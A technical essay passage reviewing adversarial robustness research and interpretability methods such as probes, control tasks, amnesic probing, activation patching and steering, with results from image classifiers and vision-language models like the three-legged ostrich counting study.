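Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because a network that had learned what the photographs visibly show would call every dog a cat and score 0%. The new network reached 43.7%, which it could do only by learning patterns that people don't notice and that also indicate the true class in unaltered photographs.

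A network that labels an altered photo of a dog as a cat may be responding to real information in the image that now matches the wrong class. Its error shows that it relies on different information than people do, and that it lacks skill at the task people had in mind, naming the visible animal. An input can contain several sets of evidence that are each enough to give the answer. A person who answers correctly from a photograph shows that one such set is present, but the training loss doesn't favour that set over any other that predicts the label equally well.

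Ilyas and colleagues also took a network that had undergone adversarial training and rebuilt each training photograph to keep only the features that this network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt photographs produced a much more robust network than ordinary training on the originals, even though the rebuilt photographs contained less information. When they rebuilt the photographs using an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

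### Replies to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the small alterations might also carry traces of visible features, so some of the accuracy with random labels might not come from non-robust features. He found that such traces could account for a small amount of that accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the fixed wrong labels control for this, because visible features then point to the wrong class and can only lower accuracy.

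The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran, in a different reply, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and that no useful classifier can be trained on them. Some adversarial examples are therefore defects of a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are really useful, given that researchers extracted them from networks trained on labelled images. This doesn't change the accuracies in the table, but it leaves open how far the features count as "real information" outside this kind of training.

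### People shown altered images

People don't always see the right answer in an altered image, and the case against these models depends on their seeing it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images altered to fool many networks also influenced people who saw them only briefly.

More time doesn't always help people recognize altered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a highly robust network. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of all the altered images no longer fit their original label. In those cases, the alteration has changed or obscured the evidence, so it is unfair to count the network's answer as an error.

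### Robustness in 2026

The standard public leaderboard for robust image classifiers is RobustBench. It measures accuracy after a fixed set of four automated searches has tried to alter each test image, with a limit on how far any colour value may move. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its models with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. The most robust models scored as follows:

| Test set | Largest change allowed, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on altered images | Best ordinary classifier, normal images |
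|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 8 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so these figures may understate what newer models can do. A stronger search might find failures that the standard one misses.

The 75% score on CIFAR-10 should probably be compared with about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that the accuracy of current methods will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading 2024 chips.

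Robust models have so far been less accurate on normal images. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that they scored 8.5 percentage points lower, on average, than ordinary models with the same architecture. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this kind of drop, since adversarial training discourages a network from using features that help on normal images. The comparison doesn't prove that this is the cause, because the models also differ in how their developers trained them.

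Models that combine images and text can be just as fragile. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model of 7 billion parameters. With its standard encoder, LLaVA correctly answered 54.5% of questions about normal images and 0% after the strongest search had altered the images by up to 8 levels. The most robust version, whose encoder had already undergone adversarial training on a very large set of captioned images, scored 49.4% on normal images and 30.2% on altered ones. Adversarial training that started from the standard encoder cut accuracy on normal images to 36.5% and left it at 0% on altered ones. These are small research models, so the figures can't be applied directly to leading commercial systems.

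Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the altered images raised the standard model's accuracy from near zero to about the level of the robust models. This held even when the search for alterations allowed for the noise, but not against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Because random noise can't add information about the answer, many of the altered images must still have contained evidence that the standard model could use but that the alteration had outweighed.

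### Robust models and human judgement

A model that resists small changes to its input doesn't necessarily rely on what people rely on. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) took four robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which two of them disagreed. One might classify an image as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes.

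Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers averaged about 50% by design, because anyone who agreed with one classifier in a pair had to disagree with the other. However, no classifier scored far above the rest, although one that shared people's judgement could have done so.

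Results from 17 other robust classifiers are easier to interpret, because Reznik and colleagues hadn't used them to generate the images. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with participants noticeably more often. Adversarial training makes a model's answers stable near its training images, but does little to constrain its answers on unusual images farther away.

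### What a reader may infer from each failure

**If a harmless change alters the answer**, the output depends on something that the correct answer doesn't depend on. The model may still use the right evidence too, as the experiment with noise suggests. The failure also doesn't show how often the model errs in ordinary use, because the change was found by searching for the worst case. The linear classifier above would give the same answer after almost any random change of the same size. Whether the failure counts against the model's competence depends on the stated range of inputs. A filter for banned images has to handle inputs from people who search for its mistakes, while a program that sorts holiday photographs usually doesn't.

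**If a change that matters leaves the answer the same**, the case against the model is more direct. Suppose a tester changes "sixty" to "forty-five" in clause 14, leaves everything else alone, and the model still answers "sixty days". The edit made no difference to the answer for that contract. The tester should first check that no other clause repeats the old period, since the edited contract would then contradict itself. The edit may also have changed the model's internal activations without changing the answer. In Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible networks, any change to the input changed the final layer, even when the class scores stayed identical.

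## Probing internal states: what is decodable and what is used

Editing clause 14 can show that a model's answer doesn't depend on the notice period, but not whether the period was missing from the model's internal states or was there and had no effect. Researchers usually train a probe to test whether the period can be decoded from those states. Showing that the model uses the period takes a further experiment that changes the states.

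### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for notice periods, a researcher would:

1. Run the model, with its weights frozen, on several thousand contracts with known notice periods.
2. Save the internal state at a chosen layer and position for each contract.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the period from the saved state.
4. Test the classifier on new contracts.

The most common probe is linear. It multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *A*, adds a vector *b*, and turns the scores *Ah* + *b* into probabilities. Other probes add one or two hidden layers. Probes are usually measured by accuracy, which means little without comparing it to the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Probe accuracy is a rough guide to usable information when the family of predictors is the family of probes.

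A language model's internal states almost always determine its whole prompt, so a powerful enough probe could work out the notice period from them even if the model had done nothing to find it.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on states from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word of a text with one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained probes of the same design on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the same 45 labels and kept it wherever it occurred. A probe could get these labels right only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

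They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe at labelling parts of speech, but it memorised far more random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo had sorted the words by part of speech. Its mistakes support this conclusion. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often labelled "Systems" as a plural name, perhaps because it combined separate signs of a plural and of a name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

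*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that there is no reason to penalise memorisation, and that a more complex probe gives a better estimate of what the states contain. It is right about that quantity, but it is more useful to know how much of the work the model has already done. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem, which is that accuracy on the control task depends on the states as well as on the probe. This accuracy dropped substantially when the states came from a randomly initialised model.

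### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A probe can also decode a property easily when the model's layers are untrained. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones, keeping its word vectors, the linear probe still scored 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can get most labels right from a vector that identifies the word.

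Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, found a more extreme case. The study trained transformers to read the digits of a whole number *n* and write the digits of *T*(*n*), which is *n*/2 if *n* is even and 3*n* + 1 if it is odd. Linear probes then tried to read properties of the calculation from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. With numbers written in base 8, they scored as follows:

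| What the probe received | Remainder of *n* after division by 16 | Leading digit of *T*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| The input digits themselves | 100% | 60.7% |
| States of an untrained encoder | 100% | 85.2% |
| States of the trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100% | 93.9% |
| States of the trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder after division by 16 is easy to decode because it depends only on the number's last two digits in base 8. For example, 173 is written 255 in base 8. The last digit, 5, is the remainder after division by 8. The digit before it is odd, so we add 8 to get 13, the remainder after division by 16. A probe can score 100% on any encoder that preserves those two digits, whether or not the encoder learned anything about remainders in training.

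A check for memorisation would have missed this, since probes trained on random labels scored at chance on every representation. Only the comparisons with the raw input and the untrained encoder reveal the problem. They also show that training made the leading digit, which can depend on carries from far along the number, much easier to decode.

Even that gain didn't guarantee correct answers. The probe read the leading digit with 94% accuracy at step 2,000, but the model didn't generalise to new numbers until about step 44,000.

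### Properties the task doesn't need

Even if a probe beats all these baselines, the model may have learned the property without needing it for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this possibility in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

They built a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help a model to tell the answers apart. They trained comparison models on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs, then probed both kinds of model for the tense of new sentences. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. These are the results for one of their recurrent networks, with chance at 50%:

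| Property | Probe accuracy when the property varied in training | Probe accuracy when it was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Memorised verbs can't explain the result for tense, because the probe's training and test sentences used different verbs. Much of the accuracy came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from about 82% to 61%. That was still above chance, and almost the same whether or not tense had varied in the networks' training data.

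Another experiment used an artificial task in which a network had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. The letter c was inserted at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although the c was useless for the task. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

These networks were small and of types that predate today's language models, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute a general rule. The experiments show that a probe can find information the task doesn't require. They don't directly show that the networks didn't use tense, because nobody altered a network's internal representation of tense to see whether its answer changed.

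### Defining use by intervention

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty earlier. Hu and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system. Only some of this activity predicted how people categorised the object, and even then the prediction doesn't prove that the activity drove the behaviour.

Baker and colleagues point out that when a rat looks for food in a maze, its brain may hold an easily decoded signal about the texture of the walls that is irrelevant to finding the food. They add that information can have a delayed effect, through memory. A language model's internal state might likewise affect a later word but not the next one, so a test of whether the state is used has to specify which output it covers.

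Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give a formal definition. A model uses a variable *M* if there are two values, *m*₁ and *m*₂, for which

*P*(output | do(*M* = *m*₁)) ≠ *P*(output | do(*M* = *m*₂)).

The term do(*M* = *m*₁) means that an experimenter sets *M* to *m*₁, rather than selecting cases in which it already has that value.

They prove that decodability doesn't imply use with an example much like this one. Let a state consist of two numbers, *m* and *z*, each 0 or 1, and let the output copy *z*. A probe that reads the first number recovers *m* with 100% accuracy:

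| State (*m*, *z*) | Probe's reading of *m* | Output | Output after changing *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing *m* never changes the output, so the model doesn't use *m*. Changing *z* always does.

Suppose *m* and *z* agree on 95% of inputs. The output then matches *m* 95% of the time, and someone who only observed the model would probably conclude that it relied on *m*. But changing *m* while leaving *z* alone would still not change the output.

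### When the scores contain the answer

Whether a model uses information can also depend on what we count as its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example in which the correct answer *Z* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model's final state equals *Z*, and from it the model computes a score of 0 for the answer "0" and a score of *Z* − 2 for the answer "1":

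| Correct answer *Z* | Score for "0" | Score for "1" | Probability of "1" | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 12% | "0" |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 27% | "0" |

The top choice is always "0", so it carries no information about *Z* and is wrong half the time, but the score for "1" determines *Z* exactly. The model therefore uses *Z* if its output is the set of probabilities, but not if its output is the top choice. Answers sampled from the probabilities would be "1" more often when "1" was correct.

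A probe on the final state would give the correct answer for every input this model gets wrong. The model does not lose the answer between that state and the scores, because adding 1.5 to the score for "1" would correct every error. The fault lies in how the model compares the scores.

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations in a real model by training one decoder on the final state and another on the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, which they asked to recall which of six listed tasks belonged to a named item. On 193 questions that the model got wrong, the state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%. The comparison gave no sign that the state held more information than the scores, but it could easily have missed a difference because there were only 20 training examples per possible answer.

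### Removing information

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to delete it from the internal states and see whether the model does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the states, and repeated this with new probes until none was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

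BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
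| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries more accurately than grammatical roles, yet removing the phrase-boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt performance (*p* = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence.

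That evidence has limits too. In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in layers before the removal.

The large drops in the table are harder to interpret, because removal can destroy much more than the target. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them.

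They then tried two methods that were more precise and removed only 41 directions for grammatical role. Word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with one and 86.8% with the other, compared with 8.7% in their rerun of the original method. Removing 41 random directions barely changed accuracy. BERT therefore appears to use grammatical roles, but most of the original drop came from damage to other information.

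Precise methods can't separate a property from everything correlated with it. In the earlier example of the state (*m*, *z*), suppose *m* and *z* agree on 95% of inputs. The original method would first remove *m*. A new probe could still predict *m* with 95% accuracy by reading *z*, so the method would also remove *z*. The output would then fail, although it never depended on *m*. Any method that erased every linear trace of *m* would have to alter *z* too.

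Removal can also be incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers largely recovered it, and probes there lost only about 6 to 13 points. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared leading methods and found that all of them had a tradeoff between removing a property completely and preserving other information. Changing a property to a different value tended to be more reliable than deleting it.

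Finally, removing one component may change how the rest of the system behaves. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers disabled some of a language model's attention heads, later components partly made up for the loss. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, whereas permanently damaging it impairs singing only for a while. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that the song depends on. Removing a component may therefore have an effect because it disturbs other parts of the system, or no effect because other parts compensate.

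### Swapping states between inputs

A researcher can also replace the notice period with another one instead of deleting it, a method known as activation patching or an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on two contracts that are identical except that clause 14 says sixty days in one and ninety in the other, then copies part of an internal state from the ninety-day run into the sixty-day run and lets the model finish. If the answer changes to "ninety days", the copied part carried information that affected the answer.

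Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a version that copies only the part of the state thought to hold one variable. Let *W* be an invertible matrix that re-expresses a state in new coordinates, and let *D* select the coordinates for the notice period. The new state is

*ĥ* = *W*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Wh*₆₀ + *DWh*₉₀].

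The swap takes the period from the ninety-day contract and everything else from the sixty-day one. Researchers train *W* so that such swaps produce the predicted answer, then measure how often they do so on new pairs. A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because general damage would rarely change "sixty" to "ninety".

A swap can copy too much to be informative. The last layer's state at the last position determines the model's answer, so copying all of it always transfers the answer without showing how the model computed it. A flexible search for the right coordinates can also mislead, much as an overly powerful probe can. Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear search can match any proposed algorithm to a network.

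Swapping also risks combining values that never occur together. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention produced states outside the natural range.

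This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. But an unnatural state can activate a pathway that no real input reaches. Suppose our toy model copies *z* unless *m* is greater than 3, in which case it gives the opposite answer. On real inputs *m* is always 0 or 1, so *m* never affects the answer. A researcher who set *m* to 5 would see the answer change and might wrongly conclude that the model normally uses *m*.

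*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far an altered internal state lies from the average natural one. It scales the distance to allow for natural variation and by default flags distances above 2. That threshold may be too strict for large states. If states consist of 1,000 independent numbers, even a typical natural state lies about √1,000 ≈ 32 units from the average, so it would be safer to set the threshold by measuring the distances of natural states.

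### Steering

Steering adds a direction to a model's internal state to push the output towards a particular answer. Researchers often find the direction by subtracting the average state on other prompts from the average state on prompts with that answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) steered the open model Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 had no effect.

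In Billa's tests, a trained probe scored above 93% at every layer, yet steering at early layers did nothing. This difference doesn't show that the model doesn't use early-layer information. Later layers compute their states from earlier ones, so that information may well affect the answer in a form that simple addition doesn't alter.

Applying the model's own output layer to its intermediate states and checking whether the correct word ranked first gave a better predictor of the effect of steering. Across 24 sets of concepts and five models, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with that effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

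Successful steering needs controls as well. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B on questions it had answered wrongly, in three ways. They pushed it towards the correct answer, towards the answer that a probe read from its state, or in a random direction of the same size:

| Training step | Errors | Repaired with the correct answer | Repaired with the probe's answer | Repaired with a random direction |
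|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

Steering along the random direction repaired a few errors, so some repairs need no information about the answer. Counting only repairs also leaves out the correct answers that steering made wrong. At step 8,000, steering by the probe repaired 56 errors, but accuracy on all 400 questions fell from 25.5% to 23.8%, so it must have made about 63 correct answers wrong. At step 143,000, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 75.3%.

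Even a large, specific improvement shows only that the added direction can control the answer. The model may not otherwise use that direction, especially if the intervention was strong. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied a feature's strength by up to 15, which could easily create states the model never produces on its own.

### What probes can establish

Sometimes it is enough to know that information is available. *Beyond Decodability* gives the example of a speech model whose states might reveal who is speaking. In wav2vec2, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy, averaged equally over speakers. This is a privacy risk even if the model never uses the speaker's identity, because anyone with access to the states can train a similar probe.

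Probes can also show where information becomes easy to read and whether training made it so, if the researcher compares the results with those from the raw input and an untrained network. Such information can be useful to another system. For example, retraining only the last layer of image classifiers made them rely less on backgrounds. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze an encoder and trained a new decoder, the part that writes the answer, on just 1,000 numbers. The decoder reached 96% accuracy with a trained encoder and 27% with an untrained one. With 50,000 numbers, both reached about the same final accuracy, so the trained encoder's features mattered mainly when examples were scarce.

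A failed probe is harder to interpret. Su and Zhang list three possible reasons: the state lacks the information, the probe is too weak to extract it, or there are too few examples to detect it. They probed the states of video classifiers for a drone's speed towards or away from the camera. The best correlation on new videos was 0.08, but their test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the classifiers could have encoded the speed moderately well without it being detected.

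## When the answer is encoded but the output is wrong

A probe can sometimes find the correct answer inside a model that gives the wrong one. Many examples come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images and usually have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small projector converts them into the format of a language model's input, and the language model writes the answer. Researchers can examine each part separately to help find where the correct answer is lost.

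### An ostrich with three legs

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct count. One pair shows an ordinary ostrich and the same ostrich with a third leg, and the question for both is "How many legs does this animal have?" Other pairs involve chess pieces, flags and logos. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it repeated its original answer after the edit. Rewording the question as "Count the legs of this animal" barely helped, and 120 of 132 answers stayed the same. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models also kept their answers to classic visual illusions after the visual evidence had changed.

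The model's internal states might not have encoded the extra leg. To check, Zhou and colleagues trained a small non-linear probe for each of the model's 36 layers. Each probe took the state at the last position of the prompt and gave probabilities for the counts from 1 to 9. They trained the probes on a separate collection of images, using only those for which the model had given the correct count.

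They then looked at edited images for which the model had given the expected but wrong count. In 49.8% of these cases, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. These figures include only layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on new images from their own collection. In later layers, the probes increasingly favoured the expected count.

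The probes were trained only on images the model counted correctly, so the true count and the model's upcoming answer always matched in training, and a probe might have learned to read the answer instead of the count. That can't explain why probes read "three" from the edited ostrich, since the model was about to answer "two", but it may explain part of the shift towards "two" in later layers. A bigger worry is that checking many layers gives the probes many chances to pass 50% by accident. It would be useful to compare how often they read "three" from the ordinary ostrich. In about half of the 3B model's failures, no probe found the true count, so the problem in those cases may be in the encoding.

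### Linking internal changes to the answer

Comparing the two images in a pair shows whether a change inside the model goes with a change in its answer. At each layer, let *s* be the probe's score for the true count minus its score for the expected count. Let *t* be the same difference in the model's own output scores. The effects of the edit are

*u* = *s*(edited) − *s*(ordinary) and *M* = *t*(edited) − *t*(ordinary).

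Suppose that for the ostrich *s* rises from −4 to 1 and *t* rises from −6 to −5. Then *u* = 5 and *M* = 1. The probe now favours "three". The model has moved slightly towards "three" but still outputs "two".

Zhou and colleagues ran a regression across the 197 pairs, with a separate baseline for each kind of image, to estimate β, the increase in *M* associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in *u*. β was 0.123 in layers 12 to 23 and 0.876 in layers 24 to 35 (0.909 with the reworded question). The link also became consistently positive only later in the network in the 7B version (from 59% of the way through) and in LLaVA-7B (from 77%).

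A strong link is no surprise so close to the output. A weak link in the middle layers may partly reflect noisier probes, since noise in *u* lowers β. Swapping states is a more direct test. At one layer at a time, Zhou and colleagues copied the last position's state from the 3B model's run on the edited image into its run on the ordinary one, and measured how far *t* moved towards the true count:

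| Point at which they swapped the state | Average change in *t* |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, before attention | 0.067 |
| Layer 27, after attention | 0.227 |
| Layer 27, at the end | 0.223 |
| Final layer | 0.301 |

Swaps in the early layers and most of the middle ones had little effect. The jump at layer 27 came almost entirely from attention, which lets the last position use information from the image positions.

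The last row also shows how little the edit affects the model. A swap at the final layer always transfers the whole output, so 0.301 is the average value of *M*. Output scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the edit typically multiplies the odds of the true count over the expected one by e^0.301, or about 1.35. If the odds of "three" over "two" start at 1 to 100, a third leg raises them to about 1.35 to 100.

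The small effect of swaps in middle layers is harder to interpret because later layers can still attend to the ordinary ostrich and pick up its two legs again. The experiment shows that changing the last position's state in a middle layer isn't enough to change the answer much, even where a probe can read the count from that state. The state might still influence the answer if the rest of the model were also processing the edited image.

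Fine-tuning raised the 3B model's accuracy on a set of these questions from 11.6% to 65.2%. The training changed only the language model, so the encoder's vectors must already have distinguished many of the edited images from the ordinary ones. When Zhou and colleagues transplanted the fine-tuned layers into the original model, the last 14 to 20 layers raised accuracy the most, while the middle layers alone raised it to only 24.3%. But the training images were the benchmark's own pictures with slight changes in colour, noise and compression, so the model may have memorised the answers without getting better at counting.

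### Answers that survive blurring

If a model answers from expectation, blurring the picture should often leave its answer unchanged. Zhou and colleagues tested this on twelve benchmarks with seven increasing levels of blur, the strongest of which made the outlines of objects unrecognisable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level. A model guessing at random on a yes/no question would do this less than 1% of the time.

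On average across the benchmarks, 32.2% of answers stayed unchanged for the 3B model, 28.7% for the 7B model and 48.1% for LLaVA-7B. In one case, the 7B model kept answering that some cows were eating hay, when the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation relied more on what cows usually eat.

The most dramatic result came from RePOPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. A model that used every sharp picture could produce nearly the same figures, so they don't show that the model could do half of the test without the picture. Suppose that half of the objects are present, and that a model answers 93% of questions correctly from sharp pictures and says "no" whenever it can't make a picture out. Under heavy blur it will say "no" every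 time, so its original "no" answers won't change. These make up half of the total, and 93% of them are correct, while overall accuracy falls to 50%.

The results of removing the image are easier to interpret. Across the same benchmarks, the three models answered 34% to 38% of questions correctly from the text alone, compared with 55% to 68% with the image. Much of their accuracy therefore depended on the image, though a good share of the questions could be answered without it.

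In September 2026, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the picture that the question was about. Zhang's index measures how much this changes the model's probabilities for the next token:

index = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)],

where *p*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* with the original image and *q*(*w*) its probability after blurring. The index is 0 if nothing changes, and Zhang treats values below 0.05 as insensitive. That cut-off allows some movement. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 82%, for example, the index is only about 0.025. Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions fell below the cut-off.

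Zhang then took 83 questions to which the model Qwen3-VL was insensitive and trained a linear probe on each model's image encoder to tell blurred images from clear ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the encoders represent the change but the language models fail to carry it through to their answers.

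This is weaker evidence than the ostrich experiment, because the third leg changes the correct answer, whereas a blur may not. If a dog is still recognisable from its blurred outline or its lead, a good model's answer should still be that there is a dog. Detecting the blur also doesn't require being able to answer the question. In a sample of 200 questions, Qwen3-VL was insensitive to the blur in about 42% of cases when only the relevant region was blurred, but in only 6% when the whole image was blurred, so the surroundings probably helped a great deal.

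Insensitivity also has no fixed relationship with error. On POPE, the yes/no test from which RePOPE comes, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth where it was least sensitive and none wrong in the fifth where it was most sensitive. On MMVP, another visual test, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive fifth.

### Language models that do worse than their encoders

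A model's encoder can sometimes support much better answers than the whole model gives. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with their own image encoders on six tasks that depend on what is visible and hardly at all on outside knowledge. In one, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and the model must choose which of four labelled points in a second photograph shows the same spot. To test the encoder alone, they took its vectors at the marked points and chose the candidate most similar to the original. These were the results for a model built on DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text:

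| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts that have the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Find the picture in the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
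| Find the odd object out | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On some tasks, the whole model did no better with the picture than with a blank image. It favoured certain answer letters in much the same way with and without a picture, which may explain how it could score below chance.

The comparison puts these models at a disadvantage because their developers trained only the projector on images and kept the language model fixed. But Fu and colleagues saw similar drops in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

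Fu and colleagues looked for where performance dropped. They repeated the vector comparisons on the image's internal states in the projector and in each layer of the language model, and accuracy stayed mostly steady until the final layer. A prompt prefix trained on 1,000 examples improved the answers only slightly, so a badly worded question was probably not the main cause. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector, and it also reduced the model's preference for certain answer letters. For matching points between views, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the correct one fell from 0.494 to 0.121, where 0 means the two are identical.

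In these tests, the encoder has an advantage unrelated to how well it represents the image. The researchers' code reads the vectors at the marked points directly, while the whole model must first find the dot and the letters in the picture. *DepthLM* suggests that this can matter a lot. It fine-tuned vision-language models to estimate distances from the camera and matched the accuracy of specialised vision models without changing the architecture. The main obstacles, according to the paper, were specifying which pixel a question is about and accounting for differences between cameras.

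Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that models often attended to the relevant part of an image even when they answered incorrectly, so finding the right place isn't always the difficulty. Attention alone doesn't prove that a model used what was there. Their stronger result is that highlighting those regions improved accuracy in several model families without further training.

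### Facts stored in the weights

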